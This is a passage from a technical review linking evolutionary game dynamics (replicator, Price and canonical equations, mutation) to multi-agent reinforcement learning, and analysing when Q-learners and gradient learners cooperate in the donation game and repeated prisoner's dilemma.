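This is exactly the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves this for any number of actions and describes the ordinary gradient as a "warped" version of the replicator equation. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) shows that the Fisher information is the same as the Shahshahani metric, which biologists had arrived at separately and which evolutionary theorists use to measure distances between populations with different shares of each type.

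The natural gradient also doesn't depend on the choice of parameters, as *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) notes. With it, a learner that can represent every mixture of actions would follow the replicator equation whether its parameter were z, x itself or something else. In a large neural network, however, calculating the natural gradient takes a lot of computation. Neural Replicator Dynamics is a compromise that takes less. Hennes and colleagues proved that it applies the natural gradient only to the softmax and the ordinary gradient to everything before it. The network's weights usually affect several actions and situations at once, so training one response may change others, and the learner no longer follows the replicator equation exactly.

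### Evolutionary stability under policy gradient

Under the replicator equation, a population that starts near an evolutionarily stable strategy returns to it. Bernasconi and colleagues proved a similar result for softmax policy gradient when a learner plays against its own current policy, which corresponds to a single population whose members meet at random. If an evolutionarily stable strategy gives every action a positive probability, a learner that starts close to it will converge to it. The extra factors in the policy gradient change the speed and path of learning but not the stability of such a strategy.

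In hawk and dove, a learner that plays against itself can settle at the even mixture, but two separate learners cannot, whether they use policy gradient or Cross learning. Bernasconi and colleagues proved that no mixture of all the actions can attract two softmax policy gradient learners from every nearby starting point, and the same is known for the two-population replicator equation. When they simulated pairs of learners in rock-paper-scissors, policies that started close together scattered across the whole range of possible strategies.

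Their stability theorem does not cover strategies that never use one of the available actions, such as always-defect. The theorem isn't needed for the donation game, because with Δ = −c the probability of cooperating falls from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1.

### The Price equation

Selection can also be written as a gradient process. The first step is the Price equation, which splits any change in a population's average trait into two parts. Suppose the trait is an individual's probability of cooperating, xᵢ. Let wᵢ be the individual's relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the population's average, and let δᵢ be the average difference between its offspring's trait and its own. Then:

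change in the average trait = Cov(w, x) + E(wδ)

The first term is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive if individuals who cooperate more have more offspring. The second term is the average change in the trait between parent and offspring, weighted by the parent's number of offspring.

To derive the equation, we weight each parent i by its relative fitness wᵢ and assign its offspring the trait xᵢ + δᵢ. The offspring's average trait is then E[w(x + δ)], and subtracting the parents' average, E(x), leaves E[(w − 1)x] + E(wδ). The first term is the covariance of w and x because relative fitness averages 1.

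Suppose half the members of a population cooperate with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8, and that payoffs in the donation game set the number of offspring. Each member receives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 on average and loses an average amount equal to its own probability of cooperating, so the two types have payoffs of 1.3 and 0.7. The covariance between payoff and probability of cooperating is −0.09. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, average cooperation falls from 0.5 to 0.41 in one generation. If every offspring's probability of cooperating were 0.02 higher than its parent's, the average would fall to 0.43.

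The covariance equals the slope of fitness against the trait times the variance of the trait, here −1 × 0.09. The slope determines the direction of selection, and the variance limits its speed. The replicator equation has the same form, with a variance of x(1 − x) if the trait is 1 for cooperators and 0 for defectors. Softmax policy gradient replaces this variance with twice its square.

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses the Price equation to put natural selection and many learning algorithms into one formula. The formula combines a force (the slope of performance) with a metric that rescales it, and may add a bias, such as momentum, and random noise. In a population the metric is the covariance of the traits, but a programmer can choose the metric for a learning algorithm. As the variation in a population shrinks towards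 zero, the slope becomes an ordinary gradient, and the formula can describe a single set of parameters.

This formula is useful for comparing methods, but fitting it is only weak evidence of how a process behaves. Frank describes it as a way of dividing up change, and the division holds whatever caused the change. Predicting whether cooperation will spread still requires knowing how fitness depends on cooperation and what variation is available.

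### Selection climbs a gradient

Adaptive dynamics, a branch of evolutionary theory, makes both of these explicit. It deals with a trait that can vary continuously and with mutations that are small and rare. Almost everyone has the same trait value, and each new mutation either dies out or takes over before the next arrives. Dieckmann and Law (1996), in *The Dynamical Theory of Coevolution*, derived the average path of such a population from individual births and deaths. The result is known as the canonical equation:

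ds/dt = ½ × μ × σ² × n × g

Here s is the resident trait, μ is the fraction of births that carry a mutation, σ² is the variance of the mutations' effects, and n is the population size. The last factor, g, is the selection gradient, the rate at which a rare mutant's growth rate changes as its trait departs from the residents'.

The equation follows from three quantities:

- How often mutants appear. The rate is the birth rate times μn.
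- How likely a mutant is to succeed. A harmful mutation dies out, and even a beneficial one often disappears by accident while it is still rare. A mutant with a birth rate of 1.1 and a death rate of 1, for example, has a 9% chance of surviving. For a small beneficial change d, the chance is about gd divided by the birth rate.
- How far a success moves the population. A successful mutation shifts the trait by d.

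The birth rates cancel when the three are multiplied, leaving μngd². Averaging d² over all mutations gives σ², and the factor of ½ appears because half the mutations go in the wrong direction and contribute nothing.

If a population of 10,000 has mutations in one birth out of 1,000, and the mutations' sizes have a standard deviation of 0.01, the factors in front of g come to 0.0005. These factors act as a learning rate. If no mutations affect a trait, it stays where it is, however steep the selection gradient. Doubling the size of the mutations makes evolution four times as fast, because larger mutations move the population further and, when beneficial, are more likely to survive.

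The canonical equation approximates a random process. Dieckmann and Law simulated the coevolution of body size in a predator and its prey, with ten runs from each of five starting points. Runs with the same starting point took different paths, but selection kept them close together. The equation also assumes that mutations are equally likely in both directions and that two trait values cannot coexist for long in one species.

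### The match with self-play

Many developers train agents through self-play, in which a policy plays against a copy of itself. The learner calculates how its reward would change if it altered its behaviour while the copy stayed the same. It takes a small step, and the new policy replaces the copy. This is naive learning against a copy, and it follows the same selection gradient as an evolving population.

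In the donation game, let a player that cooperates with probability x′ meet one that cooperates with probability x. Its expected payoff is:

A(x′, x) = bx − cx′

In adaptive dynamics, x′ is a rare mutant and x is the resident population; in self-play, x′ is the policy being updated and x is the copy it plays against. Both methods differentiate A with respect to x′ while holding x fixed, then set x′ equal to x, which gives a selection gradient of −c. The benefit b drops out because neither the mutant nor the learner can change what the others do by changing itself. Differentiating through both copies would give b − c, which favours cooperation, but the learner would then no longer be naive.

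The match extends to the factor of 2x²(1 − x)². Suppose genes set an animal's preferences for cooperating and defecting, a softmax turns these preferences into behaviour, and mutations change each preference independently and with equal variance. Applying the canonical equation to both preferences gives dx/dt proportional to −2cx²(1 − x)², the equation for softmax policy gradient. A population in which genes fix the action follows the replicator equation instead. The slow recovery of rare actions in artificial learners would therefore also appear in animals whose genes set preferences in this way.

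With several species, Dieckmann and Law obtained a canonical equation for each, in which each trait climbs its own gradient while the others stay fixed. Separate naive learners do the same. Both processes take small steps, so they can fail to reach a strategy that would be stable once reached. Dieckmann and Law point out that a strategy can resist every rare mutant even though populations with slightly different traits evolve away from it.

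A population finds the gradient through random mutations, most of which are lost, while a learner estimates it and moves all its parameters together. In the donation game, this difference affects how quickly cooperation disappears and how much the path fluctuates, but not the sign of the gradient, −c.

### Average payoff can fall

A process that climbs a gradient raises the average payoff when payoffs do not depend on what others do, but not necessarily when they do. Under the replicator equation with fixed fitnesses, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, a result known as Fisher's theorem. Bernasconi and colleagues proved a counterpart for softmax policy gradient. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the learner's expected reward keeps rising until the learner reaches the best reply.

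In the donation game the others change as well, which is why the average payoff fell along with cooperation in the earlier example with b = 3 and c = 1. When half the population cooperates, the saved costs raise the average payoff at a rate of 0.25, which equals the variance in fitness, as in Fisher's theorem. But the lost benefits lower it at a rate of 0.75, so overall it falls at a rate of 0.5. Similarly, when two naive learners play each other, each learner's step saves it some of its own costs, but its partner's step takes away three times as much in benefits.

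Selection in the donation game still follows a slope, but that slope is −c, the private return to cooperating, while the slope of the average payoff is b − c. According to *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020), the replicator equation does climb the average payoff when payoffs are linear and symmetric. In a two-player game, symmetric here means that both players always receive the same payoff from an encounter. The donation game fails this condition because when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator receives −1 and the defector receives 3.

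Evolutionary stability also does not guarantee a good outcome. Garrido-Merchán notes that in the hawk-dove game, the stable mixture is worse for the population than peaceful sharing would be. With the payoffs used earlier, doves earn 1 per encounter among themselves, while the even mixture averages 0.5.

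## Mutation and exploration

In the canonical equation, mutation only affects the speed of evolution. When a population contains a few distinct strategies instead of a continuous trait, mutation can also affect where evolution leads, because selection cannot spread a strategy that nobody has. A learner similarly cannot find out what an action earns without trying it, so researchers often treat exploration as the learner's form of mutation. The two have similar equations, but when learners escape from mutual defection, exploration is usually not the cause.

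### Mutation, drift, exploration and noise

A mutation is a random change in what an offspring inherits. It is undirected, meaning that it is no likelier to happen when it would be useful. It is also heritable, so selection can test it over many generations of descendants. Three other kinds of randomness resemble it:

| | What changes at random | Does the change last? | Can it restore a lost type? |
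|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutation** | What an offspring inherits | Yes, in its descendants | Yes |
| **Genetic drift** | The shares of existing types | Yes | No |
| **Exploration** | A single action | Only if the reward changes what the learner does later | Yes, if the action is on the learner's list |
| **Gradient noise** | The learner's parameters | Yes, until later updates change them | Sometimes |

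Gradient noise arises because a learner estimates each update from a limited sample of experience. In a Cross learner, this noise resembles drift. If cooperating and defecting both earn a reward u, the change in the probability of cooperating, x, has mean 0 and variance α²u²x(1 − x). In a population of N individuals who each inherit the type of a random member of the previous generation, the change in the fraction of cooperators, also written x, has mean 0 and variance x(1 − x)/N. A round of Cross learning with α = 0.1 and u = 1 therefore has the same variance as a generation in a population of 100. Both variances are 0 when x is 0 or 1, so neither process can bring back a behavior that has disappeared.

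Noise in a neural network can also act more like mutation. Because the network uses the same weights across situations, a random error in learning about one situation may change how the agent behaves in another, even one it has never met. But each error immediately changes the learner's only policy, while a new mutation starts in one individual and spreads only if its carriers survive and reproduce.

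### The Q-learning equation

A Q-learner keeps an estimate of each action's value, called a Q-value. After taking an action, it moves that action's Q-value a fraction α of the way towards the reward it received plus its discounted estimate of future reward. It commonly chooses actions with probabilities given by the softmax of Q/τ, where the temperature τ controls exploration. At a high temperature the learner chooses almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

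Tuyls and colleagues derived an equation for this learner in 2003, which Bloembergen and colleagues restate. For two actions, let G be the estimated value of cooperating minus that of defecting, and let Δ again be the true payoff difference. If the learner updates both estimates at the same rate, the equation follows in three steps:

- Each estimate moves towards the action's expected reward plus a term for future rewards. That term is the same for both actions in a game without memory, so it cancels, and dG/dt = α(Δ − G).
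- The softmax makes x respond to G at the rate x(1 − x)/τ.
- The softmax also ties G to x, through G = τ ln(x/(1 − x)).

Together these give:

dx/dt = (α/τ)x(1 − x)Δ − αx(1 − x) ln(x/(1 − x))

The first term, which Tuyls and colleagues called selection, is the replicator equation multiplied by α/τ. The second, which they called mutation, pushes x towards 50%. With more than two actions, the mutation term depends on the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the learner spreads its choices.

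Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, had derived an equation of the same form in a different way. Their learners add up past rewards, and their memory of those rewards decays. The entropy term looks like mutation but describes forgetting, since it comes entirely from this decay. Learners with perfect memory follow the plain replicator equation. The −G in the first step above has the same effect as this decay, because it shrinks old differences between the estimates unless new rewards renew them.

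In the donation game with c = 1, Δ is always −1, so G settles at −1 from any starting point. The learner then cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/τ)). At τ = 0.5 this is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. With α = 1, a learner that starts at 50% is at 22% after one unit of time and 13% after three. Cooperation settles at these levels for other temperatures:

| Temperature | Final probability of cooperating |
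|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 38% |

The benefit b does not affect these numbers. The learner correctly estimates that cooperating earns 1 less than defecting, and it cooperates only because the softmax sometimes selects the worse action at random.

An ordinary Q-learner doesn't quite follow this equation, because it updates only the action it has just taken. Bloembergen and colleagues describe a corrected version, frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which divides the size of each update by the action's probability, so rare actions get larger updates to make up for being updated less often. The correction can change the outcome, since without it two learners can end up cooperating most of the time.

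### The replicator–mutator equation

Biologists add mutation to the replicator equation more directly. Let fⱼ be the fitness of type j, and let qⱼᵢ be the probability that an offspring of type j is of type i. The replicator–mutator equation is:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼfⱼqⱼᵢ − xᵢ × (average fitness)

The sum counts all new individuals of type i, whatever their parents were. If offspring always match their parents, only the parents of type i contribute and the equation becomes the replicator equation. When payoffs have only a small effect on fitness and mutation is equally likely in both directions, the equation for the donation game is approximately:

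dx/dt = −cx(1 − x) + m(1 − 2x)

Here m is the rate at which mutation turns each type into the other. With c = 1 and m = 0.138, cooperation settles at 12%, as it does for the Q-learner at temperature 0.5. The two processes still differ greatly when cooperation is rare. The table compares how fast the entropy term and mutation each increase cooperation, using α = 0.5 so that the selection terms match.

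| Share or probability x | Push from entropy | Push from mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.110 |
| 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.135 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.138 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.138 |

When cooperators are rare, mutation still produces new ones from the many defectors. The entropy term contains a factor of x, so it shrinks as cooperation becomes rare and cannot restore an action whose probability is exactly 0. A softmax learner never gives an action a probability of exactly 0, but the probability can become so small that the learner would almost never try the action. Another common rule, ε-greedy exploration, is more like mutation. The learner picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate, so with two actions, each keeps a probability of at least ε/2.

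The entropy terms sum to zero across all actions, so they only redistribute probability over a fixed list of actions. The replicator–mutator equation also uses a fixed list of types, but this is a modelling simplification, because a real mutation can produce a type that the model leaves out. A learner's list of actions really is fixed, but a learner with memory can combine those actions into a larger number of strategies. With two actions and four possible outcomes of the last round, it has 16 deterministic strategies.

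### Innovative dynamics

Evolutionary game theorists also study innovative dynamics, which can bring back an extinct strategy if it would do well. A leading example is the Brown–von Neumann–Nash equation. It uses each strategy's excess payoff, meaning the amount by which its payoff exceeds the population's average, or 0 if it does not:

rate of change of share = excess payoff − share × (sum of all excess payoffs)

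If cooperation earns Δ > 0 more than defection, its excess payoff is Δ(1 − x), defection's is 0, and the equation becomes dx/dt = Δ(1 − x)². With Δ = 1, cooperation rises from 0 to 50% in one unit of time. Reaching 50% from 1% takes about as long, compared with 4.6 units under the replicator equation and 54 under softmax policy gradient. If defection earns c more, as in the one-shot donation game, the equation becomes dx/dt = −cx², and cooperation still disappears, though slowly. With c = 1, it falls from 50% to 14% in five units of time.

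Mutation introduces good and bad strategies alike, whereas these dynamics bring back only strategies with above-average payoffs, so using them requires knowing what an unused strategy would earn. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025) presents a learner that stores its most recent rewards and compares each action's average with the overall average. The paper proves that the learner's path approaches that of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash equation as the store grows and the learning rate shrinks fast enough. In a rock-paper-scissors game whose payoffs changed every 3,000 steps, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash equation adapted quickly to each change, while methods that average the replicator equation's path over time slowed down.

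The designers chose to assign an average reward of 0 to any action missing from the learner's store, and whether the action returns depends on this default. If all the learner's recent rewards were positive, the missing action looks worse than average and does not return. If they were all negative, the action returns even if it is the worst one available.

### How mutation restarts cooperation

Mutation can bring a lost strategy back into a population without any estimate of what it would earn. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak's *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (2005) studies a finite population with three strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma: always-defect, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat. The population cycles from defectors to tit-for-tat players to unconditional cooperators and back to defectors, even though always-defect is the only strict Nash equilibrium.

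The payoffs for a repeated donation game with ten rounds on average show why, here for a population of 100:

- **From defection to tit-for-tat.** Mutation produces a tit-for-tat player, who at first does worse than the defectors. Once the population contains seven such players, they earn enough from one another to do better. Drift or further mutation has to take their number from one to seven.
- **From tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation.** Unconditional cooperators earn as much as tit-for-tat players, so they can spread by drift.
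- **From unconditional cooperation to defection.** A defector earns 30 from each unconditional cooperator, while the cooperators earn 20 from each other. Selection spreads defection quickly.

Every stage needs a mutation to introduce the missing strategy, and the first two also depend on chance. Imhof and colleagues found that the population can still spend almost all its time at tit-for-tat.

Simulations with more strategies follow a similar pattern. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that a strategy usually collapses after a neutral mutant has spread and allowed another strategy to invade. In populations above 500, these indirect invasions account for more than 80% of the transitions. The choice of strategies also affects the results, and the first principle for building such models in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* is to use an unbiased list.

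A higher mutation rate does not necessarily produce more cooperation. *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) models strategies whose genes encode the probabilities of cooperating after different histories of play. Whether cooperation or defection evolved depended on the mutation rate, among other conditions.

### Exploration makes reciprocity harder to sustain

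The first stage of these cycles depends on a tit-for-tat mutant eventually meeting another one. A learner in a pair always faces the same partner, so when it starts to reciprocate, cooperation can take hold only if that partner changes too. If the partner keeps defecting, every attempt at cooperation reduces the learner's payoff by 1 and lowers its estimate of the value of cooperating.

Reciprocity also requires memory. A Q-learner that remembers the last round keeps eight estimates, one each for cooperating and defecting after each of the round's four possible outcomes. Such learners can settle on win-stay lose-shift. A player who then defects gains c in that round, but because the two moves differ, both players defect in the next round and the cheater loses b − c.

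Exploration weakens this punishment in two ways. The partner may also defect by accident, so that the moves match and no punishment follows. Random moves in the next round also narrow the difference between a round of cooperation and a round of punishment. Under ε-greedy exploration, each effect multiplies the loss by 1 − ε, so win-stay lose-shift is stable only if:

γ(1 − ε)²(b − c) > c

The discount factor γ is the value a learner places on a reward one round later, relative to the same reward now. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating is better than cheating only if γ exceeds 0.5 without exploration, or 0.62 with an exploration rate of ε = 0.1. Above ε = 0.29, even a perfectly patient learner (γ = 1) would do better to cheat.

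This is the donation-game case of a condition that Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) derived in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*. They studied pairs of learners that use a close relative of Q-learning and remember one round. Exploration can remove the cooperative equilibrium, but always-defect is stable at every exploration rate.

### Learning noise helps pairs cooperate

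Learners may not reach an equilibrium even if it is stable, so Barfuss and Meylahn also measured how often they did. They removed sampling noise by giving the learners exact averages, and started them from 250 random sets of estimates. At best, 40–50% of the starts led to win-stay lose-shift, and only when the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1. When the learners instead switched immediately to their best reply, at most 1.6% of all strategy pairs led there.

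Noise was then reintroduced by having the learners play a batch of rounds with fixed strategies and update their estimates from that limited sample. With batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the share of 1,000 pairs that played win-stay lose-shift rose steadily to more than 80%. For many other settings, the share came close to 100% after two million rounds. An exploration rate of 0.3 led to little cooperation, and very little exploration slowed learning.

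Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that noise dislodges learners from always-defect and grim trigger more easily than from win-stay lose-shift. They did not prove this, but it fits their finding that the number of pairs playing always-defect or grim trigger first rose and then fell. Like drift in the cycles of Imhof and colleagues, noise moves behaviour away from an equilibrium that learning or selection alone would not leave. Barfuss and Meylahn also compare learning noise with the randomness of finite populations, and distinguish both from exploration. However, their learners mostly stay with win-stay lose-shift once they find it, whereas the population in Imhof and colleagues' model keeps cycling among its three strategies.

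Noise in the rewards can also affect cooperation. Zheng and colleagues describe a study in which adding Lévy noise, which includes occasional very large shocks, increased cooperation among Q-learners, while adding Gaussian noise did not.

### Predicting cooperation from the basin of defection

If noise moves learners between equilibria, they should end up more often in the one that is harder to leave. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this idea on a population of grim-trigger players and defectors, using the stochastic replicator equation, which adds random shocks to the ordinary one. Defection spreads if the share of grim-trigger players is below a threshold, and the shares below it make up defection's basin of attraction. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the basin covers half of all possible shares at γ = 0.5 but only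 5.6% at γ = 0.9.

Schaefer also accounted for how strongly selection pulls towards defection and towards cooperation. The pull towards defection is the speed of the replicator equation summed over the basin of defection, and the pull towards cooperation is the same sum over the rest. At γ = 0.5 the two are equal, while at γ = 0.9 the pull towards cooperation is about 2,700 times as strong.

The test used 150,000 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. For each one, Schaefer simulated 100 games between two ε-greedy Q-learners with one round of memory, each lasting a million rounds. Cooperative strategies began to appear when the ratio of the two pulls reached a critical value:

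critical ratio = γ/(1 − γ) × ε × a constant that depends on the learning rate

The ratio predicted cooperation better than the size of the basin alone. Because ε multiplies the critical value, learners that explore more need stronger incentives before they cooperate. Schaefer also compared the learners with people in 24 laboratory treatments, and the correlations between their cooperation rates were consistently above 0.8.

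The formula describes a pattern in the simulations and has no theoretical derivation. Schaefer chose the constant to fit the simulations, and the replicator equation in the calculation describes a population with two strategies, whereas each of the two learners has 16. Still, the threshold held whether the learners started with high or low estimates, although low estimates produced less cooperation.

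### Optimistic estimates can replace exploration

Starting estimates can lead learners to cooperate without any exploration. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* for a Q-learner with one round of memory that plays against itself, with both players using the same table of estimates and starting from mutual defection.

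The proof follows the learner through three phases. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.6, they are:

1. Both players defect and earn 0, so the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 0. If the estimate for cooperating there is above 0, it eventually becomes the higher of the two, and both players switch to cooperation.
2. The players now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation approaches 1.875, the discounted value of this alternation. If the estimate for cooperating there starts above 1.875, it eventually becomes the higher one.
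3. Both players now cooperate after mutual cooperation and keep doing so. Their estimate rises towards 5, the value of cooperating for ever, and they have learned win-stay lose-shift.

The proof also needs upper limits on the starting estimates. For example, the second phase fails if the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection is too high. Bertrand and colleagues extended the result to learners that explore. With small enough learning and exploration rates, the learner very probably reaches win-stay lose-shift or the alternating strategy of the second phase. In their simulations, cooperation disappeared at ε = 0.2. A neural network they trained first against a random opponent and then against itself also moved from always-defect to win-stay lose-shift.

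Cooperation returns because of an old estimate that the learner has not yet corrected. Mutation does not depend on such an estimate, so a tit-for-tat mutant appears among defectors even if everything in their history favours defection. The shared table also matters because it makes both players switch in the same round, so the learner never finds out how much it would lose by cooperating alone. Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table their main limitation, but note that the separate learners of Barfuss and Meylahn also cooperated most of the time.

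### Cooperation without memory

Stale estimates can produce cooperation even among learners that cannot reciprocate because they have no memory of the last round. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) found this in pairs of ε-greedy Q-learners and called it spontaneous coupling.

The effect arises because each learner updates only its estimate for the action it just took. Suppose both learners cooperate and, for simplicity, ignore future rewards. Each estimates the value of cooperating at about 2. When one explores defection, it earns 3, and after a few such successes it switches. The other soon switches too, because defecting now earns it more than cooperating. Both then earn 0, and their estimates for defecting fall quickly because they defect in nearly every round. Their estimates for cooperating hardly change, because they rarely cooperate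 and so rarely receive the −1 it now earns. Once the estimates for defecting fall below those for cooperating, both return to cooperation, and the cycle repeats.

Banchio and Mantegazza approximated the learning process with a system of continuous equations and solved it for learners that start with the same estimates. Their game is a donation game with a constant added to every payoff. Partial cooperation can last if:

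ε < 1 − √(c/b)

For b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is 0.42. Below it, the learners end up either defecting or cooperating at least half the time, depending on their starting estimates. The benefit b affects the outcome in this formula, unlike in the equations for Cross learning, policy gradient and softmax Q-learning, because each learner estimates the payoff from cooperating mostly from rounds in which its partner also cooperated, and those payoffs include b. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations to extend the analysis to learners with different exploration rates.

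### Does better learning remove the cooperation?

These cycles depend on an estimation error, because a learner that estimated both actions correctly would find that defecting always earns c more. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that spontaneous coupling disappears when a learner updates all its estimates at the same rate, as the equation of Tuyls and colleagues assumes. It also disappears if the learner gets enough information about what its other action would have earned. Bertrand and colleagues likewise treat cooperation without memory as an artefact. The subtitle of *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, a 2025 study of softmax Q-learners, describes their cooperation as transient and metastable, meaning it can last a long time but isn't permanent.

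The objection has less force against win-stay lose-shift. When the stability condition holds, a learner with accurate estimates would not abandon the strategy, because cheating lowers its overall payoff. Without exploration, the strategy is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so neither player could gain by deviating after any history, including one with mistakes.

However, accurate estimates make the learners less likely to reach cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues' proof holds only when the starting estimates are within a certain range, and Barfuss and Meylahn's learners cooperated roughly twice as often when they learned from noisy samples instead of exact averages. Always-defect is also an equilibrium, so a learner that starts there needs errors in its estimates to reach cooperation, though not to maintain it.

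Zheng and colleagues review results for pairs of Q-learners in a donation game with b = 1.2 and c = 0.2, and both kinds of cooperation may appear in them. Learners that kept most of their past experience and gave high weight to future rewards cooperated at a high rate, which they sustained through win-stay lose-shift. Learners that kept their experience but gave little weight to future rewards still cooperated to some extent. Punishment hardly affects such short-sighted learners, so stale estimates are a plausible cause of their cooperation.

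Designers may also have little reason to correct the errors. If one of two coupled learners gets an improved update rule, it learns to defect. Its partner then earns −1 by cooperating, so it learns to defect too, and both learners' average payoffs fall from about 1 or more per round to near 0. For firms that set prices with such algorithms, the errors can raise profits at their customers' expense. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after pricing software spread, but only where several competitors used it. The study does not establish whether the software had learned to retaliate or had made correlated mistakes.

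## Reciprocity without copying

Noise and outdated estimates helped Q-learners escape mutual defection. A learner that follows the exact gradient of its own payoff has neither, so it cooperates more only when doing so raises that payoff, which happens when its partner returns help for help. Biologists have shown that such reciprocity can spread when individuals copy successful strategies. Gradient learners don't copy each other, and whether reciprocity spreads among them depends on how many partners each learner has and how much the learners differ.

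### Reciprocity that spreads by imitation

In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations with various reactive strategies, in which a player cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperated and q after its partner defected. Players were more likely to copy strategies with high payoffs. According to Wolfe and Plotkin's *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), the populations usually evolved towards unconditional defection, but occasionally tit-for-tat spread and was then replaced by generous tit-for-tat, which defectors could not invade.

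*Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) describes how the cooperative populations became cooperative. Defectors spread first by exploiting players who always cooperated. Once those players were rare, defectors earned almost nothing. Tit-for-tat players did well whenever they met each other, and others copied them. Mistakes then led tit-for-tat players to retaliate against each other, which favoured players who forgave about a third of defections. Sigmund told *Discover* magazine that generous cooperation was not the usual outcome.

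Under imitation, when a tit-for-tat player does well, others start playing tit-for-tat. When a gradient learner does well with tit-for-tat, its partners adjust to it without copying it, and the adjustment may make their strategies less like tit-for-tat.

### When cooperating more pays

Suppose two players with reactive strategies (p₁, q₁) and (p₂, q₂) play a very long game, and that all four probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so that the first moves do not matter in the long run. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which each player cooperates. The second player cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection, and its degree of reciprocity, s₂ = p₂ − q₂, is how much likelier it is to cooperate after a cooperation. Therefore:

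x₂ = q₂ + s₂x₁

The first player earns bx₂ − cx₁ per round. Substituting for x₂ gives:

payoff = bq₂ + (bs₂ − c)x₁

The first player can change only x₁. Each additional act of cooperation costs c and brings back bs₂ on average, so cooperating more pays only if s₂ is greater than c/b. For b = 3 and c = 1 the threshold is 1/3, and the partners below have these effects:

| Partner's strategy | s | Gain from one more act of cooperation |
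|---|---|---|
| Always-defect (0, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| Always-cooperate (1, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (1, 2/3) | 1/3 | 0 |
| Imperfect reciprocator (0.9, 0.2) | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Tit-for-tat (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |

A learner has no more reason to cooperate with a partner that always cooperates than with one that always defects, because neither responds to what the learner does. Against a generous tit-for-tat player whose probability of cooperating is higher by s = c/b (the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the partner) after the learner cooperates than after it defects, the learner earns 2 per round whatever it does, so its gradient is zero.

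The partner's s determines whether the learner raises or lowers its cooperation. How often the partner cooperates determines which of the two probabilities changes more:

- gradient for p₁ = (bs₂ − c) × x₂/(1 − s₁s₂)
- gradient for q₁ = (bs₂ − c) × (1 − x₂)/(1 − s₁s₂)

A player uses p₁ only after its partner has cooperated, so p₁ has little effect and hardly changes against a partner who nearly always defects. The division by 1 − s₁s₂ accounts for the way one act of cooperation prompts another, which prompts a third, and so on, when both players reciprocate strongly.

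Two naive learners near always-defect have s close to 0. At (0.1, 0.05), for example, s is 0.05, so a learner gives up 1 by cooperating and gets back 0.15. Both learners therefore lower p and q, and neither can gain by starting to reciprocate alone.

Selection with small mutations faces the same barrier. According to *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, p and q both rise in a population whose s is above c/b and both fall in one whose s is below it, and a population never crosses that threshold.

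Large mutations can cross the barrier. Suppose the residents play (0.1, 0.05) and a mutant plays (0.6, 0.01). The residents earn 0.105 per round from each other, while the mutant earns 0.115 from them because it cooperates slightly less. The mutant can therefore take over. Since its s is 0.59, further small mutations will increase cooperation. *A geometric process* examines a population in which mutants can come from anywhere in the square of reactive strategies and one in 10,000 takes over regardless of its payoff. In this population, cooperation is on average more common than defection if b is more than about 4.4 times c. A gradient learner cannot cross the barrier this way because it changes its strategy in small steps.

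### Why fixed pairs fail

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) measured how often two selfish learners end up cooperating. They simulated 100,000 pairs in the repeated donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, starting from random memory-one strategies. The learners used local random search instead of calculating a gradient. A learner tried a slightly altered strategy and kept it if it raised the learner's own payoff against the partner's current strategy. A run ended once neither learner had accepted a change for 10,000 steps.

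About 6% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and even fewer took turns cooperating. The vast majority ended in mutual defection. Pairs that started in mutual defection stayed there at every benefit-to-cost ratio tested.

How much two learners cooperate at the start does not predict the outcome. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin note that two always-cooperate players learn to defect, while two tit-for-tat players keep cooperating, although both pairs start with full cooperation. With b = 2 and c = 1, only one-eighth of reactive strategies have an s above the threshold of 1/2, so both strategies exceed it in only one of every 64 random pairs.

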